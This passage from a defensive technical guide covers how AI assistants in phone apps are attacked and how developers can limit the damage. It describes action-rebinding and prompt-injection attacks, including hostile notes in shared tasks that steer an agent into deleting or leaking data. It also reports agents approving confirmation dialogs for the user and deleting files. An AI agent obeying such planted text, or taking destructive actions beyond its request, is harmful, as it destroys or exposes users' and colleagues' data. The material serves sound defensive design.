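Jin and colleagues measured the 85% success rate over up to 15 test runs per task, not for a single message. MobileProbe needed an average of 7.9 runs against Gemini. A real attacker could do these runs on their own phone, but would have to guess what the victim was going to ask the agent to do. Half of the attacks used fake dialogs, and these only had to get the agent to press "Accept" to count as successful.

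Attacks meant to change data or send something without permission succeeded 89.3% to 91.7% of the time. Those meant to stop the user's task succeeded less often, 75% to 81% of the time, perhaps because they openly conflicted with the request. Excluding attacks meant to stop the task, Gemini still finished the user's task in 68.1% of successful attacks on tasks it could normally complete. In those cases, the user would have seen the expected result and might not have looked for anything else.

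### When the screen changes before the tap

An agent can also choose the right button but press a different one if the screen changes before it taps. It captures the screen, spends several seconds deciding what to do, and then taps a point on the display. Android delivers the tap to whatever is at that point when the tap arrives. If a phone call comes in while the agent is preparing to press "send", the tap may answer the call.

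Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, exploited this delay in an attack called *action rebinding*. Suppose the user asks the agent to write something in a notes app that is secretly malicious. The app shows an ordinary button for creating a note. While the model is still processing that screen, the notes app opens the task-list app, which has a delete button in the same place. The agent then taps where the first button was and deletes a task.

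The notes app needs no special permission to open another app. Its screen contains no hostile instructions, and the model's decision was correct for the screen it had seen, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing. The attacker needs to know where the buttons are on the victim's model of phone and roughly how long the agent takes, but can measure both in advance on a similar phone.

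The researchers tested six agents and measured average delays of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds between looking at the screen and tapping. Attacks that needed a single tap worked on all the agents in their reliability test. Each agent carried out at least ten of 15 harmful tasks, some of which needed several taps. All six agents sent a text message, and three deleted all files.

The longer attacks relied on the agent's attempts to recover. When an agent is in the wrong app, it usually tries to go back and continue the user's task. This returns it to the malicious app, which can show another harmless button and repeat the trick. Restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack easier, because the agent then returned to the malicious app more directly.

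At first, a confirmation dialog stopped most of these attacks. The dialog was meant to make a person stop and think, but the agents answered it on the person's behalf. The request to delete files had nothing to do with their task of writing a note, and they accepted it in only one of 60 trials. Qian and colleagues then had the malicious app first show a message about clearing temporary files to free up space, and the agents accepted the same dialog in 34 of 60 trials. Individual agents accepted it in three to ten of their ten trials.

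*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes a defence for the same problem on desktop computers. The agent takes another screenshot just before it clicks and cancels the action if the screen has changed in a suspicious way. The check has to ignore a moving clock or a blinking cursor but detect a new window. This shortens the time an attacker has from seconds to a fraction of a second, though the screen could still change after the check. A structured function call avoids this particular problem because it names the app and the function instead of a point on the screen.

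## How data inside the phone is destroyed or exposed

A harmful SQL statement, function call or tap does damage when software with rights over someone's data executes it. The extent of the harm depends on what those rights cover and on whether an intact copy of the data survives until the user notices.

### What the executor can reach

The executor can use everything in the task-list app's private storage. This includes the database, the settings, any saved attachments and often the login token that keeps the user signed in to the developer's server. Encrypting the token gives little protection against an instruction that runs inside the app, because the app has to decrypt the token to use it.

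Android's *Application Sandbox* describes a shared collection for apps' photos, videos and audio files, which has its own storage permission. Android has separate permissions for reading contacts and for changing them, so an app that can only read contacts might leak them but can't delete them.

The login token also lets the executor read and change anything on the server that the user's account can. Android Developers advises that actions started by the model have only that user's rights on the server, not those of a broader account belonging to the app. This protects strangers' data, but not the user's own tasks or a colleague's tasks on a list that the user may edit.

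The sandbox still keeps other apps out, and apps built for Android 9 or later can't make their private files readable by every other app, which was once a common source of leaks. But the sandbox doesn't restrict where an app sends its own files, and Android grants internet access without asking the user.

The model may have access to much less data than the executor. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* points out that nobody can trick a model into leaking a database or file it can't access. The function that contacts the server can attach the login token itself, so the token never needs to be in the prompt. But if the developer lets the model read an error log that contains the token, hostile text may get the model to repeat it.

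### How 240 tasks disappear from the database

Before running the flawed query, `DELETE FROM tasks`, an app can open a SQLite *transaction*, which groups changes so that they all take effect together or not at all. The app could then count the deleted rows and cancel the deletion. If the app doesn't open a transaction, SQLite commits the deletion as soon as the statement finishes, according to its documentation. SQLite has no command that reverses a committed deletion.

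The loss may spread to other tables. Suppose the app keeps 310 subtasks in a second table, each with the number of its task. The developer can declare that number a *foreign key*, which requires every subtask to belong to an existing task. The developer's settings then determine what the same statement does.

| Foreign key setting | The 240 tasks | The 310 subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Off, which is SQLite's default | Deleted | Remain, with the numbers of tasks that no longer exist |
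| On, with no action chosen | Remain, because SQLite reports an error and reverses the statement | Remain |
| On, with "set null" | Deleted | Remain, without any task number |
| On, with "cascade" | Deleted | Deleted |

The second setting would have saved the whole list by accident. But it would also stop the user from clearing a finished task that has subtasks, so a developer of such an app would probably choose "cascade", the most destructive of the four.

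Deleted rows can survive for a while inside the database file. SQLite divides the file into pages, normally of 4,096 bytes, and keeps a list of emptied pages to reuse. Pawlaszczyk, in a chapter on SQLite forensics, explains that investigators value these pages because they still hold most of the removed content. SQLite's recovery tool normally scans them too and can restore deleted data. Each new task the user enters may overwrite some of the deleted ones, so continuing to use the app reduces the chance of recovery.

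On Android, there is usually little deleted data left to recover. The build settings for Android's own copy of SQLite turn on auto-vacuum, which removes empty pages from the database file, and secure deletion, which overwrites deleted content with zeros. Android's code change note *enable secure_delete by default* gives privacy as the reason for secure deletion. It adds that remnants may persist on the storage hardware, where only a process with direct hardware access could read them.

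An app can turn off secure deletion or include its own copy of SQLite with different settings. According to SQLite's documentation, the feature is normally off, and full-text search tables may keep traces of deleted text even when it is on. A forensic laboratory might therefore recover parts of some task lists, but an ordinary user shouldn't rely on this.

### Synchronisation repeats the deletion

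An app that syncs tasks sends each deletion to a server, which passes it on to the user's other devices. Otherwise, a tablet that still held the 36 finished tasks would put them back. The server normally can't distinguish the mistaken deletion from an intended one, since both come from the signed-in app. Apple's *What does iCloud back up?* describes similar behaviour in apps such as Notes, which update all of a user's devices whenever the user makes a change.

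Suppose 60 of the 240 tasks are on a list shared with three colleagues. Those colleagues may lose the 60 tasks from their phones within seconds, even if they have never used the assistant. The server instructs their copies of the task-list app to remove the tasks, so this happens without anything breaking into their phones.

Synchronisation protects the tasks if the user loses or breaks the phone, but it also spreads the effects of a wrong instruction to every copy. A tablet that was switched off at the time still has all 240 tasks until it next connects, so a user who realises this could open it offline and copy them out. Otherwise, recovery depends on whether the server keeps old versions or has an undo feature.

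### When a phone backup helps

Android's standard backup saves up to 25 MB per app to the user's Google Drive. Android Developers' *Back up user data with Auto Backup* explains that the backup includes databases and SharedPreferences by default, though the developer can exclude files or disable it. It runs when the phone is idle and on Wi-Fi and at least 24 hours have passed since the last backup, so roughly every night. Each new backup replaces the previous one.

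Suppose the phone backs up at 2 a.m. on Tuesday and the assistant empties the list at 10 a.m. A user who notices that afternoon can uninstall and reinstall the app, because Android restores an app's data on installation. The 240 tasks come back as they were at 2 a.m., without any changes made since.

By Wednesday morning, the backup has probably replaced the good copy of the list with the empty one. Android skips the upload if an app's data hasn't changed, but emptying the list counts as a change. If the phone has been away from Wi-Fi for a week, it may still have a usable week-old backup.

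Reinstalling the app may fail to recover the tasks even on Tuesday if the list synchronises with a server. When the restored app connects, it receives a record that the user deleted 240 tasks and may delete them again, depending on how the developer handles such conflicts.

Google's more flexible backup system lets an app restore all or part of its data at any time, but developers need Google's approval to use it, according to Android Developers' *Back up large amounts of data with the Android Large Backups API*. Google typically looks for around 100 million monthly users and an average of more than 1 GB of backup data per user, so a small developer's text-only task list would not qualify.

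On an iPhone, iCloud Backup leaves out data that already syncs with iCloud, so a task list that syncs this way has no separate copy in the backup. For other apps, it takes periodic snapshots. Apple's *What is iCloud Backup?* lists the conditions for these: the device must be locked, connected to power and on Wi-Fi. As on Android, the next snapshot may contain the empty list.

People normally restore an iCloud backup while setting up a device, so restoring one to the same iPhone means erasing the phone first, which few people would do to recover a task list. A user who notices the loss before the next backup can at least preserve the existing one by turning off iCloud Backup, after which Apple keeps it for 180 days.

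### Why altered records can be worse than missing ones

An UPDATE statement replaces the old value in a row, and SQLite doesn't keep a history unless the developer builds one. Suppose the user asks the assistant to move one task to Friday, and it also changes the due dates of five others. The list still has 204 unfinished tasks and every date is plausible, so the user may not notice the error.

A user who finds the task list empty will look for a backup the same day, but may not notice five wrong dates until someone misses a deadline. If they open ten of the 204 tasks at random that day, they have a 22% chance of opening at least one of the five with wrong dates. Even then, they would have to remember the right date to recognise the mistake. The nightly backup will usually replace the last correct copy before anyone sees the error.

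Once the user finds a wrong date, they can't be sure of the other dates on the list. Restoring an old copy would bring back the right dates but erase the legitimate changes made since. If the list is shared, colleagues may assume the user moved the deadline on purpose and plan around the wrong date.

An attacker can also benefit from a change that nobody notices. When Pedro and colleagues' hostile job posting replaced a victim's email address, the account still looked normal, but password resets would go to the attacker, who would have gained nothing from deleting the address.

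The database's rules catch little of this. With foreign keys on, SQLite rejects a subtask assigned to a task that doesn't exist, but accepts one moved from task 118 to task 181. Not every alteration is worse than a deletion. A wrong colour label is trivial, while deleting the only copy of an account recovery code can lock someone out for good.

### Data needs a way out

When a model reads private data, a stranger who planted a note in a shared task can get that data only if there is some route from the app to a place they can read. If a model on the phone reads all 240 tasks and the app shows a summary as plain text, the tasks stay with the user. If the model runs in the cloud, its vendor also receives the tasks, which matters for privacy, but the stranger still doesn't have them.

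Developers can easily, by accident, add a route for data to leave the phone. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) counts any tool that can make a web request as such a route, whether it calls an API, loads an image or offers the user a link to click. An ordinary link sends data only if the user taps it or the app opens it, whereas an image can load automatically.

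A function that fetches information from the web also sends data out. If the assistant can look up opening hours online, its search terms go to a server, and hostile text could lead the model to include task titles in them. The attacker benefits only if they can see what that server receives. A function like `open_link`, which accepts any web address, lets the attacker choose the server. For a travel assistant, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests allowing only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones the agent builds.

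Email and text messages are obvious ways for data to leave the phone, but the task-list app's shared lists are another. If the assistant copies a private note into a shared task, the app syncs the note to everyone on the list, including the person who planted the instruction. The function that edits the task may look to the developer like a simple database edit.

Data can also leak through a file that another app can read. Zhang and colleagues' malicious app accessed screenshots that phone agents had saved to shared storage. An assistant that exports the task list to shared storage creates a similar risk, though the attacker would need an app on the phone that can read the file.

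If the assistant attaches the whole database file to a message and secure deletion is off, the file may include tasks that the user deleted months ago and can no longer see. A leaked login token can do more harm than a leaked task, because an attacker may be able to use the token to read or delete the data on the server. The attacks on Gemini leaked only a few meeting titles or an email's subject line, but a short token could fit in the same space.

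### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. He reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. He distrusts products marketed as filters for hostile text, because a filter that stops 95% of attacks still lets one in 20 through.

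The task-list app meets all three conditions. Its tasks are private, a stranger can write the notes in a shared task, and the assistant can send data out through images, links or the shared list. The stranger can no longer receive the private tasks if the developer shows replies as plain text, removes `open_link`, stops the assistant from writing to shared lists, and leaves no other route for sending data out.

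The stranger can still get the model to empty the list by calling `delete_tasks(status="any")`. This call sends nothing to an attacker and can work while the phone is offline. The model doesn't need to have read any private tasks, since the call contains no task's title or number. An attacker can also combine theft with deletion. In Willison's example, an email contains instructions for an assistant to forward password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox, which would hide them from the victim.

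Later that year Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that the conditions cover only theft, and welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers changes to data. Under the Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrusted input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

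An agent that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check. A new session starts with a fresh prompt that doesn't contain hostile text from the previous session.

| What the assistant does in one session | Untrusted input | Private data | Changes or sends | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises all the notes as plain text | Yes | Yes | No | May run alone |
| Clears finished tasks without seeing anything that other people wrote | No | Yes | Yes | May run alone |
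| Reads the shared notes and clears finished tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval or a reliable check |

The second row is hard to achieve because a shared task's title is untrusted text, like its notes. The app could give the model only the number and status of each shared task. It would also have to keep the summary from an earlier session out of the prompt, since the summary might contain a hostile instruction. Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations within a session if the switch blocks the attack. For example, the app could disable `delete_tasks` once the assistant has read a shared note.

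A developer could misread the second property and conclude that an assistant has no access to private data if it never sees a task's text. To protect against deletion, permission to delete tasks has to count as access to a sensitive system.

Willison supports the rule partly because of *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The strongest models have since become much harder to mislead, but the rule works even when a model is misled, because the assistant can't use `delete_tasks` if it has no access to it.

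Meta's rule does not cover ordinary mistakes. If a user with no shared tasks asks the assistant to clear out the old stuff, the session involves private data and the power to change it, but no untrusted input. The rule therefore lets the assistant run without supervision, and it may still delete all 240 tasks. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

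### Reach, recovery and visibility

The effects below assume that the app has no undo feature and that the server keeps no old versions.

| Effect | Reach | Can the user reverse it? | Will the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of tasks kept only on the phone | One phone | Often, until the next backup | Soon, because the list is empty |
| Deletion of synchronised tasks | All the user's devices and everyone on the shared lists | Rarely, unless an offline device still has a copy | Soon, though colleagues may think it was deliberate |
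| Loss of the link between subtasks and tasks | The database, and other devices if it synchronises | Partly, because the subtasks' text remains | Perhaps, as an apparent bug |
| Changes to a few due dates | The same devices and people as a deletion | Only with an older copy or a good memory | Perhaps not until someone misses a deadline |
| Leak of private notes | The attacker and anyone they pass the notes to | No | Usually not |
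| Leak of a login token | Whatever the token can open on the server | The developer can cancel the token but can't recover data already copied | Usually not until someone misuses the account |

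## Checking a generated instruction before it runs

Users often can't undo a deletion and can never undo a leak, so it is best to stop a harmful instruction before it reaches the executor. An *execution gate* is ordinary program code between the model and the executor. It can let a generated instruction run, narrow it to a smaller action, hold it until the user decides, or reject it.

### The gate as an algorithm

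The same steps work for a database query, a function call or a shell command:

```text
gate(output, user):
    call = parse(output)
    if call is malformed:                        refuse
    if call.operation is not on the list:        refuse
    if an argument has a wrong type or range:    refuse
    if the user has no right to these records:   refuse

    effect = records that the call would change
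    if effect is within the automatic limit:     run
    if a smaller, permitted call exists:         run the smaller call
    if the user may approve a larger effect:     hold
    refuse
```

Strict parsing means refusing malformed output instead of guessing at its meaning. Automatic conversion can be dangerous, for example when a script in a WebView passes text through the bridge to a function that takes a true-or-false value. Android Developers' *Access native APIs with JavaScript bridge* explains that Android's older type of bridge converts any such text to false. Suppose the task-list app has a function `clearTasks(onlyFinished)`, and a script passes it the text "true". The function receives false and deletes the unfinished tasks too.

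The gate allows only operations on a list, so it blocks anything the developer didn't think of. It then checks that each task number is a whole number in the right range and that the user has permission to edit the list containing the task. Finally, it counts the tasks the call would delete. The app might automatically run a call that deletes 36 tasks but hold one that would delete 240.

Every generated instruction has to pass through the gate, a rule that OWASP calls complete mediation. This includes calls that a script makes through a WebView's bridge. The gate also has to add up the effects of all the calls in one request, because an assistant that works in rounds can do a lot of damage in small steps.

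Some designs use one component to decide whether a tool call may run and another to enforce that decision. In *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of the Model Context Protocol, the service that runs a tool first sends the call's details and context to a policy engine. The service runs the call only if the engine permits it, and the engine can attach conditions. A small app can handle both steps in one function, but an assistant with tools from many developers may benefit from having its rules in one place.

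### Why a model can't be the gate

A developer could put "delete only finished tasks" in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. Like the rules that Pedro and colleagues tested, this would make a bad call less likely but couldn't rule one out.

A second model that approves each call has the same weakness. Suppose the main model obeys 0.21% of hostile notes and the second model misses 5% of the resulting calls. About one note in 9,500 would succeed if these failures were independent, but they aren't if both models read the note, because an attacker can write it to mislead both. A second model that sees only the user's request and the proposed call is harder to attack, though it may still misjudge a vague request such as "clear out the old stuff".

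A condition in code, such as `status = 'finished'`, gives the same result whatever the note contains. OWASP advises developers to check authorisation in the systems that carry out the action instead of relying on a model to decide whether the action is allowed. Code can contain mistakes too, but once a developer corrects one, the correction applies to every later call.

Training and prompts can still reduce how often the gate has to intervene. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. It tests a system prompt with instructions to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. It also proposes training models to tolerate temporary failures and use more powerful tools only as a last resort. However, an agent trained or prompted this way still has the powerful tool, and a hostile note may lead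 the agent to use it.

### Checks for SQL

A read-only database connection is enough to stop an assistant that only answers questions from changing data. An assistant that clears finished tasks needs write access, so the app has to check what each SQL statement does before running it.

A statement's first word doesn't reliably show its type, because a DELETE statement can begin with a comment or with `WITH`, which defines a temporary result for the rest of the statement. Google's database library misclassified statements that began with a comment until a fix in June 2025, according to the release notes in Android Developers' *Sqlite*. A parser identifies the type of statement and the tables it uses, and the gate compares these with its list. But if the gate's parser differs from SQLite's, the gate may approve a statement that SQLite interprets differently.

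SQLite has a feature that avoids this problem. An *authorizer* is a function, written by the developer, that SQLite calls while it compiles a statement and before it runs it. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* describes three possible answers for each action, such as reading a column or dropping a table:

- OK allows the action.
- DENY rejects the whole statement with an error.
- IGNORE disallows the action but lets SQLite continue compiling the statement.

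The authorizer can return IGNORE to hide private columns. If a query asks for the user's name and login token, and the authorizer returns IGNORE for the token, SQLite returns NULL in its place. But IGNORE doesn't block a DELETE. SQLite still deletes the rows, one at a time instead of all at once. A developer who relied on IGNORE to prevent deletions would let the assistant empty the task list.

An authorizer also can't distinguish a deletion of 36 rows from one of 240, because SQLite calls it before reading any rows. The authorizer can restrict the assistant to deleting from the task table, but something else has to limit which tasks the assistant deletes and how many.

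iPhone apps can call SQLite's authorizer function directly. Android's standard database classes don't offer it. The Android engineer Ahmed Ibrahim, in *Add API support for sqlite3_set_authorizer()*, added an interface for checking untrusted SQL one statement at a time, but the public classes listed in Android Developers' *android.database.sqlite* don't include it.

An Android app can carry its own copy of SQLite through Google's androidx.sqlite library. In version 2.6.0-beta01, the public API for that copy has a read-only option but no way to set an authorizer. But the library can load SQLite extensions, and an extension written in C should be able to install an authorizer when a connection opens. This is more work than most small developers will want to do.

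Android's simpler alternative is a class that builds a statement from trusted and untrusted parts. With Android Developers' *SQLiteQueryBuilder*, the developer fixes the table and adds a condition of their own, and the model supplies only a further condition:

```sql
DELETE FROM tasks
WHERE (status = 'finished') AND (<condition from the model>);
```

If the model's condition matches all 240 tasks, SQLite deletes only the 36 finished ones, because the developer's condition must also be met. A model's condition that closes the brackets early could bypass the developer's condition. The class has a strict mode to catch malicious conditions, but the developer must turn it on for each new builder.

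A separate setting, strict grammar, rejects any condition that contains another query. Android's *Strict SQLiteQueryBuilder needs to be stricter* explains that such queries can leak information indirectly. For example, a hostile note might lead the model to delete a shared task only if the user's login token starts with a certain letter. Whoever planted the note could find out if the letter is correct by watching whether the task disappears.

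A *view*, a saved query that other queries can use like a table, can limit what the model reads. The developer could create one that contains only the user's own tasks, without the notes. But the model can still write statements that read the original table directly unless the gate refuses them. An authorizer can refuse them because SQLite gives it the name of the view through which a statement reads a table. Pedro and colleagues' query rewriting limits rows in a similar way.

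To enforce a row limit, the app can count the changed rows before it commits a transaction. According to Android Developers, Android 15 added one method that counts the rows changed by the latest statement and another that keeps a running total for the connection. SQLite's count for a single statement excludes rows deleted from other tables by a "cascade", but its running total includes them. If a statement deletes all 240 tasks and the cascade deletes their 310 subtasks, the statement count is 240 and the running total rises by 550. Neither count is a reliable check on a DROP statement, so the gate has to refuse those separately.

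For apps that accept untrusted SQL, SQLite's *Defense Against The Dark Arts* suggests extra precautions, including cutting the maximum statement length from one billion bytes to 100,000 and stopping statements that run too long. These limits prevent a bad query from freezing the app, but they don't protect the task list, because `DELETE FROM tasks` has only 17 characters and finishes almost at once.

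### Checks for commands and web pages

For a shell command, the gate should choose the program itself and pass the model's text as a separate item in a list of arguments, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for phone agents. It also has to check the text, because many programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option. If the model writes a file name that begins with a dash, it might change what the program does, even though no shell interprets it. Few phone apps need to offer shell commands, and Android Developers gives a tool that can run any shell command as an example to avoid.

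For a WebView, most of the checks have to be in place before the page loads, because scripts in the page can then act without further approval from the app. Escaping the model's reply stops the browser from treating it as code. OWASP also recommends a strict *content security policy*, a list of rules for where a page may load scripts, images and other material from. If the policy forbids scripts, a script in the reply won't run even if the developer forgot to escape it. Forbidding outside images prevents data from leaking through the addresses of automatically loaded images. The policy doesn't prevent leaks through links the user taps.

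The WebView also shouldn't have a native bridge. The older kind, `addJavascriptInterface`, exposes the app's functions to every frame in the page, including those from other websites, and the app can't check which frame made a call. Android Developers' *WebView* tells developers to remove this bridge before loading untrusted content and to avoid using it for sensitive operations.

OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0097* demonstrates the danger in a sample app that displays a support form. The form's bridge has a function that reads the user's name, email address and login token, and another that changes saved settings. Any script that gets into the page can call both.

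Google's newer bridge, `addWebMessageListener`, works only for web addresses the developer has listed. Android Developers suggests that an app can generally trust messages from a listed address without rigorous checks on their content. That advice is unsafe if the page displays a model's reply and a script in the reply runs, because the script's messages come from the trusted address and pass the address check.

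### Functions with limited powers

Least privilege means giving a component only the rights its task requires. For a model, this means limiting which functions it can call and what each function can do. Android Developers' *Mitigate AI risks in your app* warns that hostile prompts can cause data loss through function calls, and says developers are responsible for safeguards such as consent, validation and access controls.

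Android Developers' guidance on excessive agency recommends a small set of functions that each do one thing. An assistant that doesn't need to browse the web or send email shouldn't have functions for doing so. The app should request as few Android permissions as possible, and each action should run with only the user's own rights. Important actions, such as deleting data, should need the user's approval, and any server involved should check each request independently.

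The same principle applies to data the app already has permission to read. Suppose the task-list app can read contacts so that users can share a list. Android Developers advises against giving the model the whole address book, and recommends a function that finds one contact by name. A hostile note could still get the model to look up a person, but it couldn't get the whole address book in one call. It might collect many contacts through repeated calls, so the gate should limit those too. Google's guidance mentions that repeated calls can also drain the battery or overload a server.

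Many agents don't follow least privilege. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, even those the current task doesn't need. AI companies recommend enabling tools only as needed, which leaves the work to the user. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that every tool a model can see is part of its standing authority, and that the model should receive a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and the user has authorised it. The task-list app could withhold the deletion function from the model until the user taps a "clear tasks" button. A hostile note would then have no effect on the list while the user is only asking questions.

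Someone still has to write the rules, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes this as an unsolved problem. It mentions inferring the rules from the user's prompt or having administrators write them. Writing rules is manageable for the developer of a task-list app with five functions, but much harder for an agent that can operate every app on a phone, because nobody has listed all the actions it might take or decided which ones suit each request.

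If the task list synchronises, the server needs its own check, because someone can alter their copy of the app to remove the check on the phone. The server should use the signed-in account to determine which lists a person may edit and ignore any user number the model supplies. The check on the phone is still useful against mistakes and malicious notes, since neither alters the app's code.

### Marking untrusted text

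Some of Google's advice works only if the model follows instructions. Android Developers recommends putting outside text between delimiters, such as an opening and a closing tag, and telling the model to analyse that text but ignore any commands in it. The app should also escape any copies of the tags in the text, so that an attacker can't insert a closing tag and make what follows look like the developer's instructions.

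Escaping the tags works because ordinary code can find and replace them. The rest of the defense is another rule in the prompt, which the model may not follow. Google doesn't report how often delimiters stop an attack.

A strict rule against following commands in outside text would also block legitimate requests such as "do the first thing on my list". A looser rule leaves the model to decide which commands to follow, and a hostile note could influence that decision.

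Delimiters are easy to add and may help, so a developer has little reason to leave them out. But `delete_tasks(status="any")` would still empty the list in an app that uses them. Checking the model's output with patterns or a schema, as Google suggests, wouldn't stop this call either, because it is correctly formed.

### The task list with two different gates

Suppose the developer lets the model write SQL. The gate accepts only SELECT, UPDATE and DELETE statements on the task table. One request may change at most 50 rows in total, because if the limit were 50 per statement, five statements could delete all 240 tasks.

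Now suppose the developer offers a function called `delete_finished` instead. The model supplies a list of task numbers, and the app runs this statement for each one:

```sql
DELETE FROM tasks WHERE id = ? AND status = 'finished';
```

The developer wrote the statement, and the model can only fill in the number. Because the check and the deletion happen in the same statement, a task stays on the list if the user reopens it just before the assistant tries to delete it.

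| What the model tries to do | SQL with a 50-row limit | `delete_finished` |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 36 finished tasks, as requested | Deletes 36 | Deletes 36 |
| Delete all 240 tasks | Refuses | Deletes only the 36 finished tasks |
| Drop the task table | Refuses | Offers no way to do this |
| Delete 118, which is unfinished, instead of 181 | Deletes 118 | Keeps both tasks |
| Delete 40 unfinished tasks | Deletes 40 | Deletes none |
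| Mark 25 unfinished tasks as finished, then delete them | Deletes 25 | Deletes 25 if another function can mark tasks as finished |
| Delete the 36 finished tasks when the user only asked a question | Deletes 36 | Deletes 36 |

The SQL gate checks the type and size of a change but not which tasks it affects. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss, but a limit below 36 would also block the user's request. A limit based on the number of finished tasks would still let the model delete 36 unfinished tasks instead.

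When the model supplies all 240 task numbers, `delete_finished` narrows the call and deletes only the 36 finished tasks. The gate could instead refuse the whole call, because 204 wrong numbers may mean the model misinterpreted the request. Refusing is usually better for deletions, because the user can ask again and leaving the finished tasks in place in the meantime does little harm.

Two functions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A function that marks tasks as finished deletes nothing, but the model can use it to mark any task and then delete that task with `delete_finished`. The developer can prevent this within a request by recording which tasks are finished when the request arrives and allowing only those to be deleted. This doesn't protect a task that the assistant wrongly marked as finished in an earlier request.

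Both gates also allow a permitted deletion that the user didn't want. Suppose the user asks which finished tasks took longest, and a hostile note leads the model to delete all 36. Both gates allow this because every number is valid, every task is finished and the user has the right to delete them. The same can happen without an attacker if the user asks to keep the finished tasks about a house move and the model overlooks some of them. To catch these cases, the app has to track where an instruction came from or ask the user.

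### What narrow functions cost

Limiting the assistant to `delete_finished` makes it less useful. An assistant that can write any SQL can delete tasks that nobody has changed since March, move everything due on Friday to Monday, or merge two projects. Under the limit, the developer has to write a function for each of these before the assistant can do it. If the assistant refuses too many reasonable requests, users will go back to doing the work by hand or choose an app with fewer restrictions.

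Each added function needs code, tests and a description in the prompt, and it gives the model more chances to choose the wrong one. A developer who tires of adding functions may offer a general one that edits any field of any task, which restores most of the original risk.

A mixed design keeps much of the flexibility. The model can write SQL on a read-only connection to answer questions and find tasks, then pass the task numbers to fixed functions that make the changes. A request about tasks untouched since March would need only one new function, which could move tasks to an archive instead of deleting them. The model could still choose the wrong tasks, but they would remain in the archive.

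Narrow functions are easiest to justify for actions that are hard to reverse. A function that changes the colour of a task's label can be quite general, because a mistake does little harm. Users can also still use the app's ordinary buttons, so when the assistant can't perform a rare deletion, they may be able to do it by hand in a minute. This reasoning is weaker for people who rely on the assistant because they can't easily use the screen.

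### Testing with worst-case outputs

Android Developers recommends regular "fire drills", in which testers put malicious instructions in the model's input and observe how the app handles them. These drills are worth doing, but they test the model and the gate together. If a strong model ignores nearly all the malicious instructions, a faulty gate may go through hundreds of tests without receiving a harmful call.

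A tester would also need about 1,425 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails on less than 0.21% of attempts. The result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and the tester would have to start again if the model or prompt changed.

To test the gate better, the developer replaces the model with a program that produces the worst outputs they can devise. Before running it, they fill a test database with the 240 tasks and another user's list, and write rules for what must never happen. For `delete_finished`, no unfinished task may disappear and nothing on the other user's list may change. The program sends an output to the gate, checks the database against these rules, restores the database and sends the next output.

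For a single task number, the program can try all 240 tasks, every task on the other list, and values such as zero, a negative number, a very large number or a word. It can't try every combination of task numbers, but random lists with repeated and missing entries should reveal most errors in how the app handles a list. The program should also try sequences of calls, because testing each function alone would miss the trick of marking a task as finished before deleting it.

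Free SQL needs a much larger test because the model can write so many different statements. The test has to include every type of statement that SQLite accepts, with comments, nested queries and unusual spacing. According to SQLite, its developers use a similar method, called fuzz testing, to look for harmful behaviour in the database engine. A gate for free SQL can pass such a test and still be unsafe, whereas a developer can check the single statement in `delete_finished` by reading it.

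The test should also include ordinary requests, because a gate that refused everything would otherwise pass. It should cover every route to the data, including any WebView bridge and, if the list syncs, the server. The developer can run it automatically after each change to the app, without paying for a model or waiting for its replies.

The program can also measure how many tasks a completely misled model could destroy in one request. The maximum is 50 tasks of any kind with the SQL gate, and the 36 finished tasks with `delete_finished` and the record of which tasks were finished at the start.

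## Restricting actions by where the instruction came from

`delete_finished` receives the same 36 task numbers whether the user or a note in a shared task prompted the deletion, so the gate can't distinguish the two cases by checking the call. It has to check where the instruction came from, which security researchers call its *provenance*.

### Labels that travel with the data

A provenance label is a record that ordinary code attaches to data as it enters the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which list who may read it. The task-list app could label the user's typed request as trusted and a colleague's note as untrusted.

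When software combines several pieces of data, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels, so anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one note, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues label a model's output as if every word in the prompt influenced it, because nobody can reliably work out which words did. After one untrusted note enters the prompt, every function call the model writes is labeled untrusted too. The note's author can't change this by writing that the note is trusted, because the label is stored separately from the text.

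With these labels, the gate can let untrusted data fill in permitted values but not choose the action. For example, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must come from trusted data, but the text of the message may come from a web page. To prevent leaks, a second rule lets the app send data only if every recipient is on its list of permitted readers.

### A planner that never reads the notes

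If an assistant uses one model to read everything, that model's prompt soon contains untrusted text, and the assistant can't do much after that. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models: a planner that receives the user's request and can call functions, and a reader that processes untrusted text and can't call functions. The app stores the reader's answers in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.

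Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the shared notes and then clear the finished tasks. The planner has the reader write the summary, tells the app to display the variable `summary_1`, and calls `delete_finished`. A hostile note can make the summary false, but it can't add a function call, because the planner never reads the note or the summary.

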